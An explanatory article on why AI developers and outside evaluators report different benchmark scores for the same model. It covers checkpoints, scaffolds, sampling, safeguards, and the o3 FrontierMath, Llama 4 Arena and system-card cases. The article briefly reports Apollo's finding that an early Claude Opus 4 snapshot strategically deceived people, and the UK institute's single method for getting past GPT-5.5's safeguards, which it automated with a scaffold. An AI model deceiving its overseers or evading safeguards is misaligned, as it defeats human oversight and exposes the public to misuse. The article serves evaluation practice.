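# Conflicting capability claims: when AI developers and outside evaluators test different versions of a model

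## How one model comes to have two scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. AI companies use benchmark scores to show what their models can do. A model's developer, the company that trained it, usually publishes scores on release day, partly in a blog post and partly in a system card, a longer document about how the developer tested the model and what risks it found. Outside evaluators then run their own tests. An evaluator may be the benchmark's maker, a nonprofit, a commercial testing firm or a government institute. Sometimes the developer and an outside evaluator publish different scores for what looks like the same model on the same benchmark.

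Each score supports a capability claim, a statement that the model can do something to a stated degree. When two such claims conflict, it is usually because the two sides tested different things under the same name, though readers tend to suspect cheating or a mistake.

Developers' own scores are influential, and readers often have little to compare them with. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements. Baack and colleagues argue that these announcements now largely define the state of the art, and that developers choose benchmarks more to position a product than to allow comparison.

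Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared its own results on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, with the results developers had reported for models released between 2023 and 2025. Most pairs agreed closely, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But GPQA is among the simplest benchmarks, since the model reads a question and picks one of four answers. Tests in which a model works for hours with software tools have many more parts, and two testers can set up each part differently.

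### One task inside the developer

Suppose a benchmark has 100 programming tasks. In Task 41, the model has to repair the code of a small web server that crashes when it receives a very long request. The benchmark's software then sends the repaired server that long request and twenty ordinary ones, and the model earns the point if the server answers them all.

Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Engineers save the weights repeatedly during training, and each saved state is a checkpoint. One product name may cover several checkpoints, from before and after release. For this test, the developer uses a checkpoint from three weeks before release, in a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

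Some company's servers then have to run the model. That company is the host, and here the developer is its own host.

On its own, a model only turns text into more text. To repair a server, it needs software that gives it instructions, lets it open files and run commands, and feeds the results back. This software is called a scaffold, or in many sources a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, stresses that anyone who tests an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) is testing the model and the scaffold together. The developer in the example uses a provider scaffold, which has features the developer built for its own model. This scaffold includes a debugger and a routine that condenses earlier steps when the session gets long.

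The developer next chooses the sampling settings, which control how the model generates answers. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and picks each one partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can have different results. The temperature setting controls how random the picks are, and a token limit caps the length of the answer. Many models also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think before answering. The developer chooses high effort and a generous token limit, gives the model three attempts at each task, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

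The number of attempts alone can change a score substantially. Suppose the model repairs the server in 60% of attempts and the attempts are independent. With three attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. If all three must succeed, the chance is 0.6³, or about 0.22. Anthropic calls the "at least one of k" measure pass@k and the "all k" measure pass^k. Unless a report states which measure it used, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects a strong model or a lenient rule.

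The model passes task 41 on the second attempt. The other 99 tasks go through the same process, and the developer publishes a score of 78%. The work on prompts, tools and settings to get a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. The public sees only the average, but the developer also keeps an item-level record, with the result for each task and ideally the full transcript of what the model did.

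### The same task from outside

An outside evaluator now runs the benchmark through the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets customers' programs send requests to the model and receive its replies. The request includes a product name, which now points to the released checkpoint. That checkpoint has had three more weeks of training, including some refusal training, so the two tests already differ before the model receives the task.

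The two tests also differ in their safeguards. Requests to the public model first go through a classifier, a smaller program that screens them for dangerous content. Task 41 involves code that makes a server crash, which looks a lot like preparation for a cyberattack, so the classifier blocks the request. The developer's system then sends the task to an older, weaker model and returns that model's answer, called a fallback. If the evaluator doesn't notice the fallback, the final score combines results from two models.

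The host can differ too, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and serve. Epoch AI ran several of them on GPQA-Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, changing only the host. Some hosts returned empty replies or cut replies off below the limit they advertised. When requests for OpenAI's gpt-oss model went to Amazon through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, the correct reasoning effort setting never reached Amazon's servers, and the model performed the same at all three effort levels. For this reason, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) to check early results against published scores and investigate any large discrepancy before continuing.

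The developer and the evaluator deliberately use different scaffolds. The evaluator wants to compare many developers' models, so it uses the same standard scaffold for every model, with a command line and no debugger. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Epoch reports that changing the scaffold alone made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. No other choice in setting up a benchmark mattered as much.

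The evaluator also pays for every token, so it allows one attempt per task at medium effort. It may set other sampling options by its own standard rule. For speed tests, Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* sets the temperature to 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for others, unless the developer specifies something else. Such differences can be harmless. Epoch looked at four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found that they used different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. When it varied prompts and temperatures for gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could produce on so few questions.

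Finally, the tasks and the marking can differ. The evaluator in the example uses a newer edition of the benchmark, which replaces six faulty tasks and rejects any repair that disables one of the server's features. A developer may also run only part of a benchmark. Epoch notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure.

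Task 41 fails, and the evaluator publishes 61%. Neither side has misreported anything. The gap of 17 points has at least six possible sources, and some may raise the evaluator's score while others lower it. For instance, three more weeks of training could have made the released checkpoint better at programming, which would hide part of the drop the fallbacks caused. Because such effects can offset each other, matching scores don't prove that the tests were the same.

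### What each side can usually see

The invented evaluator had ordinary customer access. Real ones sometimes get more, but the typical imbalance looks like this:

| | Developer | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Many checkpoints, before and after release | The released product, or one version shortly before release |
| Safeguards | On or off, as the test requires | Usually on |
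| Reasoning text | Complete | Sometimes complete, sometimes missing |
| Scaffold | Tuned to the model over months | Standard, or adapted in days |
| Time before release | The whole of development | Often about a week, or none |
| Test questions | Public benchmarks and internal tests | Public benchmarks and sometimes private questions |

Researchers classify access by how much of the model a tester can see. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. White-box access also lets the tester see the model's weights and internal activity, and gray-box access lies somewhere between. Internal teams may have white-box access, while outside researchers often query the deployed system, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

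Black-box access varies in what it includes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list what a developer could offer without giving access to the model's internals: earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw reasoning text, and a way to switch off the classifiers. Evaluators get these inconsistently, and they get little time. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, Charnock and colleagues write, evaluators usually can't build a scaffold suited to the model or rerun tests that failed. But during a longer window the developer may keep changing the model, and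 the evaluator can end up with careful results for a version that nobody releases.

Developers still decide how much evaluators see, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, and they can reduce access as well as expand it. Anthropic gave government testers its systems at several stages of development in 2025, but a year later it gave the UK institute no pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

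Developers have reasons to limit outside access to their models. They want to protect trade secrets and private data, and outsiders have used even plain API access to extract training data and to train copies of a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether more queries or computing power could make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internals each auditor could read, how many queries it could make and how large it was. For estimating whether a model treats two groups differently, extra queries and computing power mattered more than deeper access. But when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, access to the internals was decisive. These were simulations, and the second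 task used small classifiers, so it is unknown how far queries and computing power could replace access to a frontier model. Still, in a dispute over scores, more queries through the API may settle how well a model performs but do much less to establish that the answers are what the developer says they are.

Private questions give the evaluator an advantage of its own. A model trained on a benchmark's questions may score higher than it would on unfamiliar ones, and keeping the questions secret lowers that risk. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, five of the nine tests in the firm's main index are private, and they make up 60% of the total. But a developer who doubts the result can't inspect the questions or the marking. The secrecy is also incomplete, because every question sent through the API reaches the host's servers.

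### Why an error in either direction matters

An inflated score misleads people who base spending decisions on it. A company that buys a model to repair its software gets the 61% performance, because it doesn't have the developer's scaffold or three attempts at each task. Investors who trust the inflated score can also misjudge a developer's lead. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, warn that high-stakes decisions about regulation, funding and deployment already rely on questionable readings of benchmark results.

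A deflated score is more dangerous when the test concerns a harmful ability. Developers and governments use some benchmarks to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and they find a low score reassuring. Finding the flaw in task 41's server takes much the same skill whether someone wants to repair it or exploit it. The evaluator's 61% measures what a customer gets when the safeguards work. Someone who gets past the classifier can use the underlying model, which may be much more capable. Charnock and colleagues call a missed ability of this kind a false negative. They expect that better access would reduce both false negatives and false positives, in which evaluators overstate a danger.

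Poor elicitation can make a score too low or too high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that weak elicitation leaves abilities hidden, while repeatedly adjusting prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score will overstate what the model can do. A developer that wants to release a model has a commercial interest in a high score for programming but a low one for cyberattack skills, so on a safety test the lower of two scores is the one that suits the developer.

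### The order of work

Two conflicting scores are easiest to reconcile by writing out both capability claims in full and comparing them before rerunning any tests. Salaudeen and colleagues give policymakers three questions to ask about a single claim, which also work for a pair: what exactly is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the claim matches the test. Many disputes should end at this step, because both claims will turn out to be true but about different things.

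If the claims do conflict, the two sides can first compare the checkpoint, anything that stood between the evaluator and the model, the scaffold, the sampling settings, the tasks and the scoring rule. If these don't explain the gap, the next step is to test whether chance could. If it can't, the two sides can change one factor at a time and rerun the benchmark until the scores match. This is expensive, but it goes much faster when both have kept item-level records.

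To prevent future disputes, developers and evaluators can agree on access before the test and keep records that others can use. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The hardest case is when a developer won't release its weights and an evaluator won't reveal its questions. One proposed solution is attestation, in which the hardware produces cryptographic evidence that particular code and data ran in a sealed environment. Each side can then check the test without seeing what the other put into it.

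## Stating both claims in full before comparing them

A benchmark score usually reaches readers as a product name, a benchmark name and a percentage. Written out as a complete sentence, the claim behind it has this form:

*On this date, this tester ran this version of the model on this edition of the tasks, with this scaffold and these settings, counted a task as solved under this rule, and got this score.*

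Where the tester hasn't published a detail, the sentence should include the word "unknown" rather than a guess, which other people will repeat as fact. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends a similar list for evaluation reports. OpenAI also wants evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing and how they checked for distortions such as refusals or questions the model had already seen.

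### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said on a livestream that every model then available scored below 2% on FrontierMath. He said OpenAI was getting over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers.

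OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Two days after the release Epoch published its own result, which was about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. Written out field by field, the two claims have little in common beyond the names of the product and the benchmark:

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A version of o3 from before release | The released o3 |
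| Problems | 180, from the edition of 26 November 2024 | 290, from the edition of 28 February 2025 |
| Scaffold and tools | Unknown | Epoch's own, with Python |
| Reasoning effort | Unknown | Not given in press reports |
| Token limit | Unknown | Probably 100,000 per problem |
| Attempts per problem | Unknown | Not given in press reports |
| Scoring rule | Unknown | One point for each correct answer submitted |
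| Who ran it | OpenAI | Epoch |
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |

The token limit in Epoch's column is an inference. Epoch raised its limit tenfold in November 2025, to the current 1,000,000 tokens.

OpenAI's December chart also had a lower figure for o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote in a comment on the blog post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that the announcement had two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. So OpenAI had already published a number close to Epoch's four months earlier.

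Glazer didn't know what the higher score meant, and other readers guessed. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) pointed to the charts for OpenAI's previous model, o1, where the solid part of each bar was accuracy on a single attempt and the shaded part was a majority vote over 64 attempts. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* took the darker bar to mean 6 attempts per problem and the lighter one the best of 1,000. Those numbers look like the 6 and 1,024 samples that OpenAI chose for o3 on a different benchmark, ARC-AGI, so they may have nothing to do with FrontierMath.

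The meaning of the 25% depends on which reading is correct. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 30% of its attempts, and its wrong answers vary widely. A single attempt scores 0.3 points on average. A majority vote over 64 attempts scores the full point almost every time, because the right answer is by far the most common one. If the Interconnects reading is correct, one model could have produced both bars, and Epoch's result should be compared with the lower one.

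### What could explain the gap

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's test. Its methods page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, gives three possible explanations for the difference: OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, it may have used more computing power, or the results may differ because one test had 180 problems and the other had 290.

The change of problems could explain much of the gap under extreme assumptions, but hardly all of it. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. Suppose Epoch kept those 180 problems when it enlarged the benchmark, except for any among the ten it made public. In the worst case, o3 had solved all ten published problems and could solve none of the added ones. It would still have 35 correct answers out of 290, or 12%.

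Computing power is the best supported of the three because Chen mentioned it in the original claim, but the amount OpenAI used is unknown. The scaffold is also unknown, though OpenAI's other results show that scaffolds can matter this much.

The "model version" field adds a fourth explanation missing from Epoch's list. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said in April 2025 that the company had optimised the production o3 for speed and everyday use, so its benchmark results might differ from December's. ARC Prize, which had tested an early o3 on ARC-AGI, likewise said the released model was different and smaller.

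OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), published that August, lists o3 at 15.8% with high reasoning effort and only a Python tool. OpenAI's own later figure is therefore well below the 25% from December, which suggests that much of the December score depended on a model version or a budget that customers never got. But we also don't know which edition of the problems, what token limit or how many attempts produced the 15.8%, so we can't use it to work out how much each cause contributed. Some of the remaining six points may also be chance.

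In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 123 problems were corrected and five removed in the three tiers that made up the original benchmark. Scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Both o3 scores come from the faulty first version, so both probably understate what the models could do. The errors don't obviously favour either tester. In early 2026 Epoch still presented its three explanations only as possibilities on its methods page.

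### The larger gap for o3-mini

The same dispute had already come up over a smaller model. When it released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that the model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems at high reasoning effort. Epoch measured 11%, also at high effort. One mathematician who had written problems for the benchmark complained under the same blog post that it was exhausting to find out how well any given model did on FrontierMath.

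OpenAI's claim about o3-mini was more complete than its claim about o3. OpenAI named the reasoning effort and a Python tool, specified that the model had solved the problems on the first attempt, and called the numbers provisional. Epoch's scaffold also lets models run Python, so access to the tool can't fully explain the difference in results. "First attempt" seems to exclude picking the best of many submissions, although a scaffold could still generate several answers internally and submit one.

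Glazer had seen the reasoning text from OpenAI's high-scoring run and described it as extremely long. The model challenged its own reasoning, corrected many of its errors and backtracked until it reached a high-confidence answer. Glazer was fairly sure that the public could not get this level of performance from o3-mini. Glazer's account is direct evidence for the computing-power explanation, and better evidence than anyone outside OpenAI has published for o3.

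The scaffold may also have contributed. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave three scores for o3-mini at high effort on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs: 39% with the public scaffold Agentless, 48.9% in the main chart, and 61% with an internal scaffold built to get the most out of the model. If different organisations had published the 39% and the 61%, the scores would have looked like another dispute.

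OpenAI reported over 28% on the hardest of FrontierMath's three tiers, barely below the overall score. But when Epoch ran o3-mini at medium effort, the model did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. Longer reasoning might have narrowed the gap between tiers by helping most on hard problems, but nobody has shown that it did.

### OpenAI's stake in the benchmark

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which complicates the "who ran it" field. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems and owns them. It also had the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch was still finalising that set after OpenAI announced o3, so the set couldn't be used to check the December score. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement,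 and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reports that an Epoch director said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. The title quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, on how OpenAI presented o3. Marcus wanted the company to disclose whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly.

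OpenAI had access to most of the 290 problems in Epoch's test, which raises a fair question about whether either score measures mathematical ability but does less to explain why the scores differ. If OpenAI had trained o3 on those problems, the released model should have done well in Epoch's test too, unless the company had trained only the December version that way. Tuning is a more likely cause of a gap. A company that has the problems and answers can adjust its prompts and scaffold until they work well on that benchmark, which would raise only its own score. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this.

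Epoch AI later used its held-out problems to check a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. On a harder extra tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro, but they came more than a year too late to settle questions about o3.

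### The question behind each score

Once both claims are stated in full, the next step is to identify what each tester wanted to know. In its 2026 guidance, OpenAI sorts claims into three kinds. Elicitation claims describe what a system can do with the strongest credible setup, safeguard claims describe how well the protections around a model withstand a particular kind of attack, and comparisons describe how models perform under equivalent conditions.

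OpenAI's 25% was an elicitation claim. By the company's current standard, it should have come with a description of the scaffold and tools, the tokens, time and money spent, and an argument that the setup was a fair proxy for the claimed ability. Chen described the setup only as "aggressive". Epoch's 10% was closer to a comparison, because Epoch runs many developers' models through a common setup, though it makes exceptions, for instance when a host's servers keep failing.

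Neither score measured safeguards, which have little reason to block mathematics problems. On a test of cyberattack skills, the statements "this model can break into the network" and "the safeguards stop most people from using it that way" can both be true. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, its experts found a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, build a scaffold that applied the method automatically. OpenAI concludes that testers should match their effort to the attacker they have in mind. Testers who try only simple prompts can support only a narrow claim about safety, while those with an unrealistically large budget may exaggerate the danger.

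Two scores contradict each other only if their full statements match in every field and the results differ by more than chance allows. The o3 scores differ in at least the model version and the tasks, and almost certainly in the budget, so both may be accurate.

OpenAI's critics still have a point, because many people who heard Chen in December thought the o3 they would soon be able to use could solve a quarter of FrontierMath. OpenAI never said so, but it used the product's name and gave few details. Epoch's result contradicts that implied claim.

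### Which score for which decision

For risk assessment, the best achievable score is the most useful. Someone who wants to misuse a model can build a better scaffold, spend more, and try again after each failure. In the UK institute's tests on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI therefore argues that testers should report a result that is still rising as a lower bound. Even a low success rate can be worrying if attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs $20 and one in twenty succeeds, a success costs $400 on average.

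A score that is expensive to produce can also give early warning of what will soon be widely available. By August 2025, GPT-5, which any customer could use, scored 26.3% on FrontierMath with only a Python tool. The editions of the benchmark may differ, but that level of performance had needed special settings in December 2024, less than eight months earlier. A government that had planned around o3's 10% would have had less time to prepare.

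Nobody knows when they have reached a model's best achievable score. That score also depends on how much effort and money went into each model, which makes it a poor basis for ranking models. Testing them under equal conditions is better for that purpose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a human would need. It uses the same tasks and scoring method for all models and a small set of scaffolds. When METR changed its software and expanded its tasks, it retested models under the new setup to keep the results comparable.

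A shared scaffold can suit one model better than another, so equal conditions aren't necessarily neutral. OpenAI acknowledges that a standard scaffold may hide abilities, and suggests choosing one scaffold or a small set in advance. Its example of a suitable shared scaffold for programming tests is its own product, Codex CLI. A competitor might reasonably ask for a different one, or for results from several.

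A buyer needs a third kind of score, one that measures what the product does at the settings and price on offer. None of OpenAI's three kinds quite covers this, though the company does ask evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, because users are likely to work with it. For someone choosing a model in April 2025, Epoch's 10% was much closer to the truth than OpenAI's 25%. But not every user got exactly the performance Epoch measured. ChatGPT ran o3-mini at medium effort by default, and only paying users could select high, the setting behind both the 11% and the 32%. A score meant for buyers should therefore name the subscription or API setting as well as the model.

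### What headlines leave out

Chen compared o3's score at aggressive settings with other models' ordinary scores. Many people then repeated the result without mentioning the settings. The Interconnects article summarised it as a step from 2% to 25%, and Second Thoughts called it a twelvefold improvement. If o3's lower bar was close to 10%, as Epoch's later result was, the lead over other models was about fivefold. OpenAI's model was still far ahead, but the size of its lead was doubtful.

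*OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) also left the conditions out of its opening when it reported the correction, stating that the model had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated. Further down, the article explained that both the model and the test had changed since December. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would think that Epoch had repeated OpenAI's test and got a different result.

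Even experts can read too much into a bare percentage. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes its author's alarm at the 25%, and Glazer at first expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the IMO. But as far as the author knew, o3-mini couldn't solve a single recent IMO problem. In the author's own trials, mostly on problems from a Hungarian high school competition, it did somewhat worse than the author had in 9th grade. The author attributed this mainly to the type of problem, since FrontierMath problems require a number or another answer that a program can check, whereas IMO problems require proofs. The "tasks" field should therefore describe what the model had to produce, as well as how many problems there were.

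OpenAI later gave its test conditions in a footnote to *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025). The company reported 27.4% on FrontierMath for a new system that could use a browser and a terminal, and said this beat its earlier models by a wide margin. According to the footnote, OpenAI ran the new system with up to 128,000 tokens per answer, and Epoch graded the answers. Epoch had both run and graded the older models, o3 and o4-mini, with Python but no browser or terminal, and with up to 100,000 tokens. The results were averages over 16 attempts at each question. Readers who saw only the percentages would credit the whole margin to the model, but with the footnote they can see that part of it may come from the extra tools and the larger token limit.

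## Checking that both sides tested the same checkpoint

The model version is the first thing to compare, and it is easy to get wrong because a developer can reassign a product name to different weights.

Developers and outside evaluators can end up testing different versions for ordinary reasons. Training continues while testers work, so an evaluator who starts a month before release will usually have an older checkpoint than customers get. The developer may tune one version for conversation and another for general use, or reserve the version that uses the most computing power for internal use. Some products also combine several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, with smaller models taking over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI keeps training the router, so the same question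 can reach a different model a month later. Hosted models also change after release. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024 and launched an improved version twelve days later.

### A version tuned for the leaderboard

LM Arena, now Arena, is a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a rating on the Elo scale from chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. When Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, then the second highest on the site.

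Meta had earned that rating with a version it didn't release. Its launch materials mentioned an "experimental chat version", according to the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying*, but the headline rating appeared under the name Maverick. After complaints, the arena published more than 2,000 of the votes and the models' answers. The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The arena then tested the released version, and voters ranked it below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

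Meta said it had been experimenting, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at the company, also denied that Meta had trained on benchmark test sets, and blamed uneven results on hosts that were still stabilising their setups. The denial may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about versions, because a company can enter a specially tuned model without training it on test questions. Hosting problems can't explain why the arena had a different model either.

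Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later went further. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* in January 2026, he told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" its results a little by entering different models in different tests to raise its scores. If that's true, the problem extended beyond the arena, and there may have been no single model with all the scores Meta advertised. LeCun was leaving to found a startup and criticised Meta's management in the same interview, so he wasn't a neutral witness, but the arena's records confirm one such case.

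In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters, and promised to update its rules. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), require a developer that wants a public rating shortly before release to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Votes from anonymous testing before release count only towards a preliminary score until enough new votes come in.

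Developers may still test several variants anonymously and release the one they prefer. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Because ratings are noisy, picking the highest of many favours a variant whose rating was raised by luck. Arena's *Our Response*, a reply to critics, estimates this effect at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it disappears as new votes arrive. A more basic weakness of the written confirmation is that Arena can't inspect a closed model's weights, so it has to take the developer's word.

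### A preview that customers never got

In the dispute over o3 and FrontierMath, the tester and the problems changed along with the model. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, allows a cleaner comparison because ARC Prize tested both versions of o3 on its set of 100 semi-private tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 the preview scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

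At high effort the released model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, with 82% accuracy. That is about 30 correct answers, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard, partly because the answers returned first were more often right.

The released o3 differed from the preview in more than size, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. It could process images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat, and customers couldn't get as much computing power as the preview had used. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but said it hadn't trained the released model on them directly. "Low" meant six samples per task for the preview, but a reasoning effort setting for the released model. With so many changes at once, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the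 drop from 75.7% to 41% came from the weights.

ARC Prize could show what each version scored, but only OpenAI knew how the two models differed. On release day, ARC Prize added a warning to its December article that the released model was not the one it had tested, and it published new scores six days later. This is roughly how such a case should go, although for almost four months the preview's scores were the only ones available.

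### Safety results from an earlier checkpoint

A mix-up over versions matters more when the test informs a release decision. When OpenAI published its system card for o1 in December 2024, readers noticed that the new model did worse on some tests than its predecessor, o1-preview. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run those tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by thezvi, argues that this made the problem worse, because OpenAI was supposed to check o1 for dangerous abilities before releasing it and had checked a weaker model.

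Two weeks after the release, OpenAI (2024) added a section to the card that listed two checkpoints. It had tested refusals and similar behaviour on the released version, but its dangerous-capability tests and the external red teaming (attempts by outsiders to provoke harmful behaviour) had used a "near-final" one. Both had the same base model, and later training had improved how well the model followed instructions and formats. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied. Before this, even a careful reader had to guess which checkpoint each test had used. Thezvi had assumed that the refusal scores came from the old checkpoint and that METR, the evaluation nonprofit, had probably tested the final model, but according to OpenAI's list, both guesses were wrong.

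Better instruction-following can matter a great deal when a model has to use tools. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious, and some of these came from using the tools incorrectly. A checkpoint that follows instructions better could turn many such failures into successes without any gain in knowledge. OpenAI's judgement may still have been right, but rerunning a few of the dangerous-capability tests on the released model would have provided stronger evidence. OpenAI's next disclosure was clearer. Its *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, named both checkpoints and specified which tests used the older one.

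A sharper disagreement arose over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that the snapshot strategically deceived people more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in its system card and released a later version. It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot's strong tendency to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Most of Apollo's tests used prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". These tests measured how the model tends to behave rather than what it can do, but as with capability tests, results from one version may not apply to another.

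Apollo could show how the snapshot behaved in a defined set of tests, but those results were weak evidence about the released model. Anthropic had run its own automated audits of the final version in similar scenarios, and believed that it now behaved roughly like other deployed models. But it acknowledged that it had no results from Apollo's tests on that version. Both could therefore be right, and running Apollo's tests on the final version would have settled the matter. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found it strange that Anthropic hadn't brought Apollo back for the final model.

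*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* warns that an obvious flaw in an early snapshot can hide other flaws. Testers may blame the system-prompt problem for behaviour that has another cause and would survive the fix. Anthropic thought the problem explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely".

### Whether an earlier checkpoint is good enough

The main argument for testing an earlier checkpoint is that it saves time. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude compiled and miclchen spot-checked. Four weeks is 20 business days, the EU code's minimum for most evaluations. If OpenAI had finished training first and then given METR the same four weeks, it would have had to release GPT-5 about a month later.

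An evaluator that gets access late may have nothing to report. Apollo received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, less than two weeks before the launch, and gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long. As a compromise, developers can provide both early and final versions. OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates, although the METR results in the o3 system card came from earlier checkpoints.

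Late training may also leave a model's abilities largely unchanged, as OpenAI assumed for o1. In that case, an early result is enough if it falls far enough below the danger threshold. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it solves 60% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and the early checkpoint solves 35%. If earlier models gained at most 10 points between that stage and release, the developer can safely conclude that the released model is below the threshold. If the checkpoint solves 52%, the developer has to test the released model too, because a 10-point gain would put it above 60%.

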